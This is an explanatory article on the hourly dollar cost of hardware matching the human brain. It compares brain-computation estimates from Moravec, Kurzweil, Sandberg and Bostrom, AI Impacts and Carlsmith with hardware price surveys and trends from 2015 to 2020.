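# What an hour of brain-equivalent computing costs

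## The calculation and the brain estimates made before 2015

Brain-equivalent computing means running a computer fast enough to match a human brain. Nobody has measured how fast that is. Roboticists, neuroscientists and futurists have been estimating it since the 1970s, mostly to forecast when machines might do what people do, and their figures differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Multiplying any of these figures by the price of computing gives a cost in dollars per hour, which can be compared with a wage. Hardware that did a brain's work for $5 an hour would undercut most workers in rich countries, provided someone had written the software, but it would have almost no customers at $5 million an hour.

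The calculation is a single multiplication:

$$\text{cost per hour} = \text{brain FLOP/s} \times \text{price of one FLOP/s-hour}$$

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored to a limited number of digits, and FLOP/s is the number of these a computer performs each second. The first factor is the speed that an author judges enough to match a brain, which has to be a judgement because brains do no floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that any figure is a translation of brain activity into FLOP, and that one author may count a FLOP for every time a neuron could fire, while another counts all the arithmetic in an accurate model of the cells.

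The second factor is the price of one FLOP/s of capacity for one hour, enough for 3,600 operations. A buyer can calculate it by amortisation, which spreads a machine's purchase price over the hours it will run, while a renter can divide a cloud company's hourly rate by the FLOP/s that the rented machine delivers.

Suppose a machine costs $30,000, delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs without a break for three years, or 26,280 hours. Each hour costs $30,000 / 26,280, or about $1.14, so one FLOP/s sustained for an hour costs $1.14 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a brain needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, matching it takes ten such machines and costs $11.40 an hour. If a cloud company rents out the same machine at $3 an hour, matching the brain costs $30 an hour. If the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the hourly cost is $1,140 for an owner and $3,000 for a renter.

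AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed the prices of both rented and purchased hardware in *Current FLOPS prices* (2017). Amazon was renting out a machine for $0.621 an hour to customers who paid for three years in advance. A benchmark measured its speed at 97.5 GFLOP/s (billion FLOP/s), so it cost about 0.6 cents per GFLOP/s-hour. For purchased processors, AI Impacts counted only the chip's retail price. A complete server cost about 36% more than its four processors, and three years of electricity added about 13% to the hardware cost. Rent already covers these costs and the provider's profit. Speed is also uncertain, because manufacturers publish theoretical peaks, which AI Impacts thought might be anywhere from slightly too high to ten times too high.

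The hourly price also depends on how long the machine lasts. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over a four-year life and $5,000 a year over eight. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over five or six years, and quotes a critic who thinks its real life is much shorter. A wrong guess about lifetime might double or halve the hourly price, while the choice of brain estimate can change it by a factor of millions.

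### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its anatomy is well understood, and robot vision programs do a comparable job, so it offers a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina gets through roughly ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

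$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 10 \text{ per second} \times 100 \text{ instructions} = 10^9 \text{ per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up the retina estimate by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Instructions and floating-point operations differ, but they are comparable for estimates this rough.

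Much of the result depends on the scaling factor, which Moravec had changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his first attempt, in the early 1970s, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he turned to the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³. For the 1998 figure he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised the estimate by another factor of ten.

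Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to Moravec's method in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which also includes comments by the economist Robin Hanson and Moravec's replies to both. Sandberg argued that the retina is highly optimised, fairly uniform and necessarily flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in far more computing. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but by that ratio it would be too large. His alternative estimate assumed that the cortex has 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons each and that every column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links, each carrying 100 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, that is 10¹⁶ instructions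 per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, using the same material and energy, so volume should track computing better than the number of neurons does. He conceded that the retina might be untypical, but said it might do either more computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, because vision matters so much, or less, because it has to stay thin and transparent. This is a fair defence of volume as a neutral choice, but it doesn't show that the ratio is right to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred.

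Moravec used chess to check his retina-based estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent, for chess alone, to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the near-even match consistent with the retina estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina estimate had been 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have seemed just as plausible. The chess comparison makes a brain figure far below 3 million MIPS less plausible, but it gives little indication of how far above that the true figure is.

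Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, without simulating the individual neurons. Divided among 100 billion neurons, the figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each. He wrote that this is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron," which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second.

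### Matching the function or simulating the cells

Deep Blue matched Kasparov's results without using his methods. Similarly, a computer might do everything a brain does without modeling a single cell. Building a model of the brain is a different project with a different cost, and Sandberg later took it up with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), they examined what it would take to scan a particular brain and build software faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They define a simulation as something that mimics outward results, and an emulation as something that also mimics the internal chain of causes.

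Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave figures for both targets in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Later writers took up the lower one, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he believed sufficient for "functional emulation of human intelligence" (quoted in Grace 2015). He reached it much as Moravec had, by scaling up from parts of the brain whose job software could already do, including the circuitry that locates sounds and a patch of the cerebellum. This gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, which he raised to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. For simulating individual neurons and their connections in detail, he gave about 10¹⁹. An earlier estimate of his, which Sandberg and Bostrom list, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶.

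The engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, argued that Moravec and Kurzweil did not really disagree, since Moravec was modelling mental functions from the top down and Kurzweil was simulating the brain in more detail. That description fits Kurzweil's multiplication over neurons better than his 2005 figure, which was a functional estimate with a safety margin. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still uses the round figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as its unit for one brain, though it acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer" and that the estimates it draws on range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.

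Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and did not pick one number for the computing required. For most levels, they calculated it by multiplying the number of parts, the FLOP needed to update each part and the updates per second. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants expected emulation to need one of three levels in the middle of the list.

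| Level | What the model keeps track of | Multiplication | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Which neurons connect, when each one fires, and the changing state of each synapse (the junction between two neurons) | 10¹⁵ connections × 10 FLOP × 10³ steps a second | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | The same, plus ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ FLOP × 10⁴ steps a second | 10²² |
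| Metabolome | The same, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry | 10¹⁶ compartments × 10² metabolites × 10³ FLOP × 10⁴ steps a second | 10²⁵ |

Sandberg and Bostrom give a total of 10¹⁸ for the spiking network, but the factors they print multiply to 10¹⁹. Later writers repeat the 10¹⁸ figure.

The jump from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ comes mostly from a question in biology, and little from disagreement over the number of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom call the question scale separation, meaning whether there is some level below which fine detail stops affecting what happens above. If the chemistry inside a synapse matters only through its effect on signal strength, a model can replace it with a simple rule and avoid most of the computation. The model has to include the chemistry if no simple rule captures its effects. The workshop poll recorded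 informed people's guesses, and two participants thought that emulation might at first need the states or locations of protein complexes, at 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. A model that tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Sandberg and Bostrom assign Moravec's estimate to this level.

Sandberg (2016) wrote in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that assuming a number of operations for the brain and deriving an energy cost from it "will give you any answer you want." A dollar cost derived this way has the same problem.

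### Asking when, not how much an hour

These authors had nearly everything they needed to calculate an hourly price, but instead they chose a sum of money and worked out the year in which it would buy a fast enough machine.

Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for a computer that matched the brain. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his brain figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine on one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and expected humanlike machines at the $1,000 price in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. Kurzweil used the same threshold and expected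 a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020.

$1,000 is a very strict test of affordability. Grace objected that a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Hall had made a similar point in 2006, arguing that a corporation would value a good artificial decision-maker at a million dollars or more, so the date that mattered was when a million dollars would buy enough computing. Sandberg and Bostrom also used $1 million, and estimated that it would buy enough computing for the spiking network in 2019 if the price of computing kept falling as fast as it had for supercomputers, or in 2042 if it fell at the slower rate of ordinary computers. For the metabolome, the years were 2044 and 2087.

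Hall came closest to a current price. In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* (2009), he treated Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second as an upper bound, because the retina is probably highly optimised and much of the brain is wiring. He divided this by ten to get a lower bound, which gave a range of 10 to 100 trillion. The cheapest raw computing then came from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. They cost about $2,500 per trillion operations per second, including memory, disks and the rest of the system. Hall therefore estimated that a machine to match a brain would cost between $25,000 and $250,000.

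Over three years of continuous use, Hall's machine costs between $0.95 and $9.50 an hour, excluding electricity. On the same terms, Moravec's $1,000 is about 4 cents an hour and Sandberg and Bostrom's $1 million is about $38, so their forecast dates differed partly because they considered different prices affordable. Moravec had once given a running cost, in his exchange with Hanson, where a toy model of research spending had an early AI occupying a supercomputer at $10 million a year, or over $1,100 an hour. He expected few applications to be worth that much. None of them calculated an hourly cost. Grace did so for AI Impacts in 2015, with results from $3 to $1 trillion an hour.

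## The first hourly prices, published by AI Impacts in 2015

In early 2015 AI Impacts was surveying the cost of computing hardware. That April, in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Katja Grace (2015) multiplied the lowest price in the survey by estimates of brain-equivalent computing power from Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. She used the same hardware price throughout, so her results vary only because the brain estimates do.

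The survey, which AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* reproduces, covered 22 machines. AI Impacts took their speeds from benchmarks, which time a computer on a standard task such as multiplying large matrices, and ignored the manufacturers' theoretical peaks. The best value came from pairing a GPU with a CPU, the general-purpose processor at the centre of an ordinary computer. Six such combinations cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOP/s. Titan, a $97 million supercomputer, came to $5.51, and CPUs on their own cost at least $11. Over three years of continuous use, $3 per GFLOP/s becomes:

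$$\frac{\$3}{10^9 \text{ FLOP/s} \times 26{,}280 \text{ hours}} \approx \$1.1 \times 10^{-13} \text{ per FLOP/s-hour}$$

Grace rounded this to $10⁻¹³. GPUs reach such speeds only on highly regular calculations that they can split into many parallel parts, and nobody knew whether software that matched a brain would use such calculations. If it had to run on CPUs, every price in the post would be about four times higher.

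Moravec had given his estimate in instructions, so Grace converted it with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to data on past computers. In millions of operations per second, it reads MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. For 100 million MIPS:

$$2.3 \times (10^8)^{0.89} = 2.3 \times 10^{7.12} \approx 3 \times 10^7 \text{ MFLOP/s} = 3 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

At $10⁻¹³ per FLOP/s-hour, that costs $3 an hour. Individual computers vary widely around the formula, but the conversion makes little difference here, since counting each instruction as one FLOP would have given $10 an hour.

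| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, April 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil, functional estimate | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

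*Costs of human-level hardware*, a companion page AI Impacts published in July 2015, gives another range, from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. It uses nearly the same brain estimates and the same $3 per GFLOP/s, but spreads the purchase price over five years, or 43,800 hours, where Grace had used three. A FLOP/s-hour then costs $7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and every result falls by about two-fifths. The page also gives purchase prices, from $100,000 to $3 × 10¹⁶. The higher price is hundreds of times the world economy's annual output, so nobody could make the purchase on which the top hourly figure is based.

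### Costs outside the $3

Grace's price covers only processors. A complete server would have added 36%, though AI Impacts expected this extra cost to shrink in larger installations, and electricity would have added 10 to 13%. Together, these would have raised the cost of matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power to about $5 an hour.

Renting made a much larger difference. Amazon charged customers who paid three years in advance about $1.17 an hour for a 97.5 GFLOP/s machine. That is 1.2 cents per GFLOP/s-hour, roughly a hundred times the cost of owning GPUs. Cheaper providers seemed to charge about half as much. At those rates, matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would have cost between $180 and $360 an hour, more than most people earn. AI Impacts doubted that a cloud company's extra expenses could explain even a fiftyfold gap. The gap was partly due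 to Amazon's machine running on CPUs. Renting cost about 15 to 30 times as much as owning the cheapest CPUs in the survey.

Both adjustments raise the price, but the $3 per GFLOP/s figure may have been 10 to 100 times too high, as AI Impacts concluded two years later.

### When a brain would cost $100 an hour

Grace then asked when each brain would become cheap enough to compete with a person who costs $100 an hour. She assumed that the price of computing would keep falling tenfold every four years:

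$$\text{years to wait} = 4 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{price per hour in 2015}}{\$100}\right)$$

The spiking network had to become a thousand times cheaper, which would take until 2027 at four years per tenfold fall in price. Electrophysiology needed seven tenfold falls, which gives 2043, and the metabolome needed ten, which gives 2055. These dates are later than the ones Sandberg and Bostrom had forecast for a $1 million project using supercomputer prices, and earlier than their forecasts using the prices of ordinary computers.

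The four-year rate came from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared four histories of computer prices. In all four, prices fell tenfold about every 3.5 to 4 years in recent decades. The histories were not fully independent, because two of them used data that Moravec had collected. A third was a Wikipedia table, and AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to verify its 2015 entry but could not.

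Most of the histories also counted instructions or a mixture of standard operations, while Grace was pricing FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's record of FLOP/s per dollar, the best long one, showed a tenfold improvement only every 7.7 years. At that rate, the spiking network would reach $100 an hour in 2038, electrophysiology in 2069 and the metabolome in 2092. In 2015, the four-year rate was a reasonable reading of the most recent data, though AI Impacts later found that progress had already slowed.

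### If Moravec was right

Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain had cost less than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009, yet no machine had taken over such workers' jobs. Her $3 result depended on Moravec's estimate, her conversion and the hardware price. If all three were roughly right, and hardware mattered far more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Since the revolution had not come, at least one of these conditions had to be false, but the result doesn't show which. Brains might need much more computing than Moravec thought, or a computer as fast as a brain might be of little use to people who don't know how to program it.

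Grace described two extreme possibilities for software. If the brain uses simple algorithms, someone with enough hardware could try out a few brain-like programs and soon match it. The other possibility is that the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no feasible amount of hardware could replace. She thought the truth probably lay somewhere between, which would make human-level AI unusually likely, though far from certain, to arrive when brain-equivalent hardware does.

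On this view, a low hourly price can move a forecast in either direction. It is a reason to expect AI sooner if it means the hardware will arrive earlier than expected. But if the hardware arrived years ago and AI did not follow, that is a reason to think software is the harder part and to expect AI later.

Grace used Moravec's brain estimate, but Moravec had expected humanlike machines only in the 2020s. They hardly disagreed about hardware prices. His 1997 graph of computer prices, extended to 2015, has $1,000 buying about 2.3 million MIPS, which Grace's formula converts to $1 per GFLOP/s, compared with $3 in her survey. At $3, a computer that matched his brain estimate cost about $90,000. The price had to fall by a factor of about 90 to reach the $1,000 that Moravec considered affordable. At Grace's rate of decline, that would take about eight years, until 2023, which is within the decade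 he had forecast.

Grace and Moravec disagreed about how much people would pay for the hardware to run an AI. Grace expected someone to build one by the time the hardware cost $1 million at the latest, because a computer that could replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about that much. This assumes that the computer works about 18 hours a day, since earning $1 million at $50 an hour takes 20,000 hours. Grace wrote that she did not understand Moravec's position well. His argument that supercomputers were too scarce to use for a person's job is weak once anyone can buy the same computing power in graphics cards for $90,000.

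### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

All five prices depend on someone's judgement of how much arithmetic a brain does. In May 2015 AI Impacts tried to check them by counting something easier to observe, the signals that pass between neurons. A roughly comparable benchmark for supercomputers is traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer generates a huge random network of points joined by links and searches through it, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. The score depends mainly on how quickly the machine can move data. In large computers, moving data often takes more time and money than the arithmetic.

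A brain can't run the benchmark. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) instead treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, and counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed:

$$(1.8 \text{ to } 3.2) \times 10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 2) \text{ spikes per second} = (0.18 \text{ to } 6.4) \times 10^{14} \text{ TEPS}$$

AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The spike rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Grace explained in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015) that AI Impacts used the rate at which neurons fire because nobody had found out how often synapses carry spikes. The comparison also assumes that following a link does the same work as passing on a spike, and it ignores any communication inside a neuron. For these reasons, AI Impacts called the result a lower bound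 on the communication needed to simulate a brain's connections and firing.

AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* based its price on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that held the record at 23.8 trillion TEPS. Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over a five-year life, and its electricity cost another $395 an hour. A billion TEPS therefore cost about 26 cents an hour, and the equivalent of a brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. A similar machine called Mira seemed to be three times cheaper, but its price was a projection from an unknown source. An iPad 3, bought for $350 and used for five years, supported the 26-cent figure because it worked out at the same price per TEPS.

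The $100,000 an hour for Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network falls within the new range, but this is weak confirmation. Their model updates every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, while AI Impacts counted only the spikes. The brain's total is therefore thousands of times smaller in TEPS than in FLOP/s, but the two costs are close because one TEPS cost about 2,600 times as much as one FLOP/s.

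AI Impacts expected the communication cost to fall to $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, assuming that the price of TEPS would fall as fast as it thought the price of FLOP/s was falling. In 2025 NVIDIA reported a record of 410 trillion TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 AI chips, which is well inside the range for a brain. If each chip, with its share of the network, cost $1 an hour, a billion TEPS would cost 2 cents an hour. The price would then have fallen by a factor of 13 since 2015, compared with about 300 under the assumed trend. A brain's worth of communication would still cost about $360 to $13,000 an hour.

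Sequoia's buyer gets both its TEPS and its FLOP/s for one price, so the costs of communication and arithmetic should not be added together. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that supercomputers usually have just under 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, so a machine with a brain's TEPS would also deliver about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Disk storage is separate equipment, so its cost can be added, but AI Impacts estimated that enough disks to hold a brain's memories would cost at most 7 cents an hour.

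A computer that must meet both requirements therefore costs at least as much as the more expensive of them. Under Moravec's estimate of the brain, the price would rise from $3 an hour to at least $4,700. But the efficient programs Moravec had in mind would not need to pass on every spike, so the communication estimate would not apply to them.

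## Revised prices and Carlsmith's brain estimate, 2017 to 2020

In November 2017 AI Impacts repeated its price survey and found that one GFLOP/s of hardware cost between $0.03 and $3. The lower figure came from graphics card specifications, and the upper one was AI Impacts' 2015 price, which supercomputers still matched. If the lower figure was right, the 2015 price was up to 100 times too high.

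AI Impacts did not believe that hardware had improved nearly that much in two years, and attributed the gap to "error and noise". In its 2017 data, the cheapest cards cost less than $1 per GFLOP/s as early as 2008, so the two surveys give different prices for the same years. In January 2018 AI Impacts wrote that it had still not resolved the discrepancy.

Some of the gap comes from measuring different things. The 2015 speeds came from benchmarks, while the 2017 speeds for graphics cards were theoretical peaks, which can be ten times too high. The benchmarks also multiplied matrices in double precision (64 bits per number), while the $0.03 price is for single precision (32 bits). In double precision, the cheapest cards cost $0.30 per GFLOP/s, because manufacturers had designed them for graphics, which rarely needs the extra digits. The 2015 price also included a CPU for each graphics card,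 which the 2017 price left out. Together, the differences in speed and precision could explain up to a factor of 100. AI Impacts knew that the measurements were not fully comparable, but did not expect this to matter so much.

The 2017 page also contains a slip in its hourly price. Over three years of continuous use, the range works out as:

$$\frac{\$0.03}{26{,}280 \text{ hours}} \approx \$1.1 \times 10^{-6} \qquad \frac{\$3}{26{,}280 \text{ hours}} \approx \$1.1 \times 10^{-4} \qquad \text{per GFLOP/s-hour}$$

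AI Impacts printed hourly prices of $1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to $1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per GFLOP/s, which are ten times too low. At the low end of that range, Kurzweil's functional estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $1.10 an hour, when the correct figure at $0.03 per GFLOP/s is $11. Elsewhere on the page, AI Impacts gives $3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a graphics card used for "around three years", but that is $0.03 spread over a single year.

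### A slower fall in price

Grace's 2015 forecasts assumed that computing would keep getting ten times cheaper every four years. In 2017 AI Impacts checked this against recent graphics cards and found that a tenfold fall in price was taking 10 to 16 years. It used Wikipedia's list of theoretical peak performance and launch prices, and old web pages from Passmark, a benchmarking company, which ranked cards by measured performance per dollar. The Passmark data gave a tenfold improvement every 12 years. Neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown seems to have happened earlier, or to reflect a difference in what the older records measured.

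AI Impacts acknowledged problems with the quality of this work. Benchmarks with the same name gave different results at different times, and the researchers often found errors only because a result looked unbelievable. They warned that any errors they had missed probably made the results easier to believe.

The lower price and the slower trend pull Grace's forecasts in opposite directions. Starting from $0.03 per GFLOP/s in late 2017, with a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years, her five brain estimates come out as follows:

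| Brain estimate | Cost per hour, 2017 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour | Grace's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $0.03 | Already below | 2009 |
| Kurzweil, functional estimate | $11 | Already below | 2019 |
| Spiking neural network | $1,100 | 2028 to 2035 | 2027 |
| Electrophysiology | $11 million | 2068 to 2099 | 2043 |
| Metabolome | $11 billion | 2098 to 2147 | 2055 |

For the spiking network, the lower starting price and the slower price decline nearly cancel out. The more detailed models need so many tenfold price falls that the slower decline matters far more than the lower starting price. These are all the optimistic dates. At $3 per GFLOP/s, the date for even the spiking network would be 2048 at the earliest.

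In 2020 AI Impacts returned to the trend with better data, including 38,138 retail and resale prices for 352 graphics cards. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* gives three rates of decline, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Single-precision operations were getting ten times cheaper every 17 years. Half-precision operations, which use 16 bits for each number and are accurate enough for most machine learning, were getting ten times cheaper every 10 years. Prices fell fastest, tenfold in about 5 years, for half-precision "fused multiply-adds", in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. NVIDIA had recently begun putting special circuits for these into its chips, because neural network computation consists largely of such operations.

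The faster rates may not last. Circuits for different kinds of arithmetic compete for limited space on a chip. AI Impacts suggested that half-precision performance might be "catching up" as designers gave it more of that space, which they cannot do indefinitely. The record low price for single precision had not fallen either. AI Impacts found no card cheaper than $0.03 per GFLOP/s at launch, and nobody claimed the $20 it offered on Facebook for finding one.

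### When a brain's worth of hardware costs a human wage

In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts combined its new prices with an estimate of the brain's computing power and an assumed human wage of very roughly $100 an hour. At that wage, the 26,280 hours of a three-year hardware life come to $2.6 million, so hardware competes with a person once $2.6 million buys enough of it to match a brain.

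For the brain, AI Impacts used 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which it had derived from its count of signals between neurons. Dividing by $2.6 million gives the price-performance that hardware must reach, 4 billion to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Hardware in 2017 offered 0.3 billion to 30 billion. AI Impacts took annual growth to be somewhere between 16%, which is tenfold in 16 years, and 78%, which is tenfold in four. The wait in years is then:

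$$T = \frac{\log(\text{FLOP/s per dollar needed} \,/\, \text{FLOP/s per dollar in 2017})}{\log(1 + \text{annual growth})}$$

With the lowest brain estimate and the cheapest hardware, 4 billion divided by 30 billion at 16% annual growth gives −14 years, so hardware passed the threshold around 2003. With the highest brain estimate and the most expensive hardware, 130 billion divided by 0.3 billion gives 41 years, or about 2058.

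Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate, which gives the widest range because slower progress puts a future crossing later and a past one earlier. At 78% growth, the same calculation gives −3.5 to 10.5 years.

If the machine had to compete with someone earning $10 an hour, every date would be more than 15 years later at 16% growth. The $2.6 million figure also depends on the machine having paying work day and night, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year.

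AI Impacts then repeated the calculation using probability distributions instead of endpoints. This gave −14 to 22 years for the brain estimates above, and −31 to 99 years for a much wider set. AI Impacts gave the narrower set 60% of the weight and estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already passed the threshold, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

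### Carlsmith's four methods

A much more thorough brain estimate appeared in September 2020. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, wanted one for its forecasts of how much computing it would take to train advanced AI. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He warns that they were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower figures.

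Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to build a bridge by studying the only bridge in town. Counting its bricks tells you how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's parts. Processes inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so the model can leave out any internal detail that does not change those signals.

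Carlsmith's calculation starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumed that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. Many earlier estimates used a higher rate, often about 100 spikes a second, as Bostrom's did in 1998. Carlsmith thought this was far too high because spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

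In the simplest model, a spike changes the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP, to compute. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits of precision would be enough for this. His upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as a synapse's effect rising and fading over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated would take 40 FLOP to model.

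A model also has to compute whether each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, even when no spike arrives. Of the models Carlsmith considered, the simple function used in artificial neural networks needs the least computation, at 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, needs the most within his range, at about a million FLOP/s per neuron.

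The brain also learns, mainly by changing the strength of its synapses. Simple learning rules take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the standard method for training a neural network roughly doubles the computation needed to run it. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike.

| Part of the model | Low estimate (FLOP/s) | High estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses | 10¹³ spikes × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ spikes × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ |
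| Firing decisions | 10¹¹ neurons × 100 FLOP/s = 10¹³ | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁶ FLOP/s = 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | Less than 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ spikes × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith added no computing power for the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, or the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. His overall range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

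The three rows agree closely because Carlsmith did not work them out independently. He started from 1 FLOP per spike, added a hundredfold margin, and checked that this would cover plausible models of firing and learning. The range also depends on computing nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network updates every synapse a thousand times a second, which alone accounts for a factor of at least 1,000 between their figure and his.

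The functional method, which Moravec had also used, estimates the computation needed to do the retina's job and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gave these higher figures little weight, partly because the networks may use far more computation than necessary.

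Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, using a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second. For his middle estimate, he assumed that fully human performance would take 100 times more computing power, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he calls the numbers behind it "very made-up".

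The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. This is not a strict ceiling, because the brain may not work like computer arithmetic. Several experts were nonetheless confident that matching the brain would take much less.

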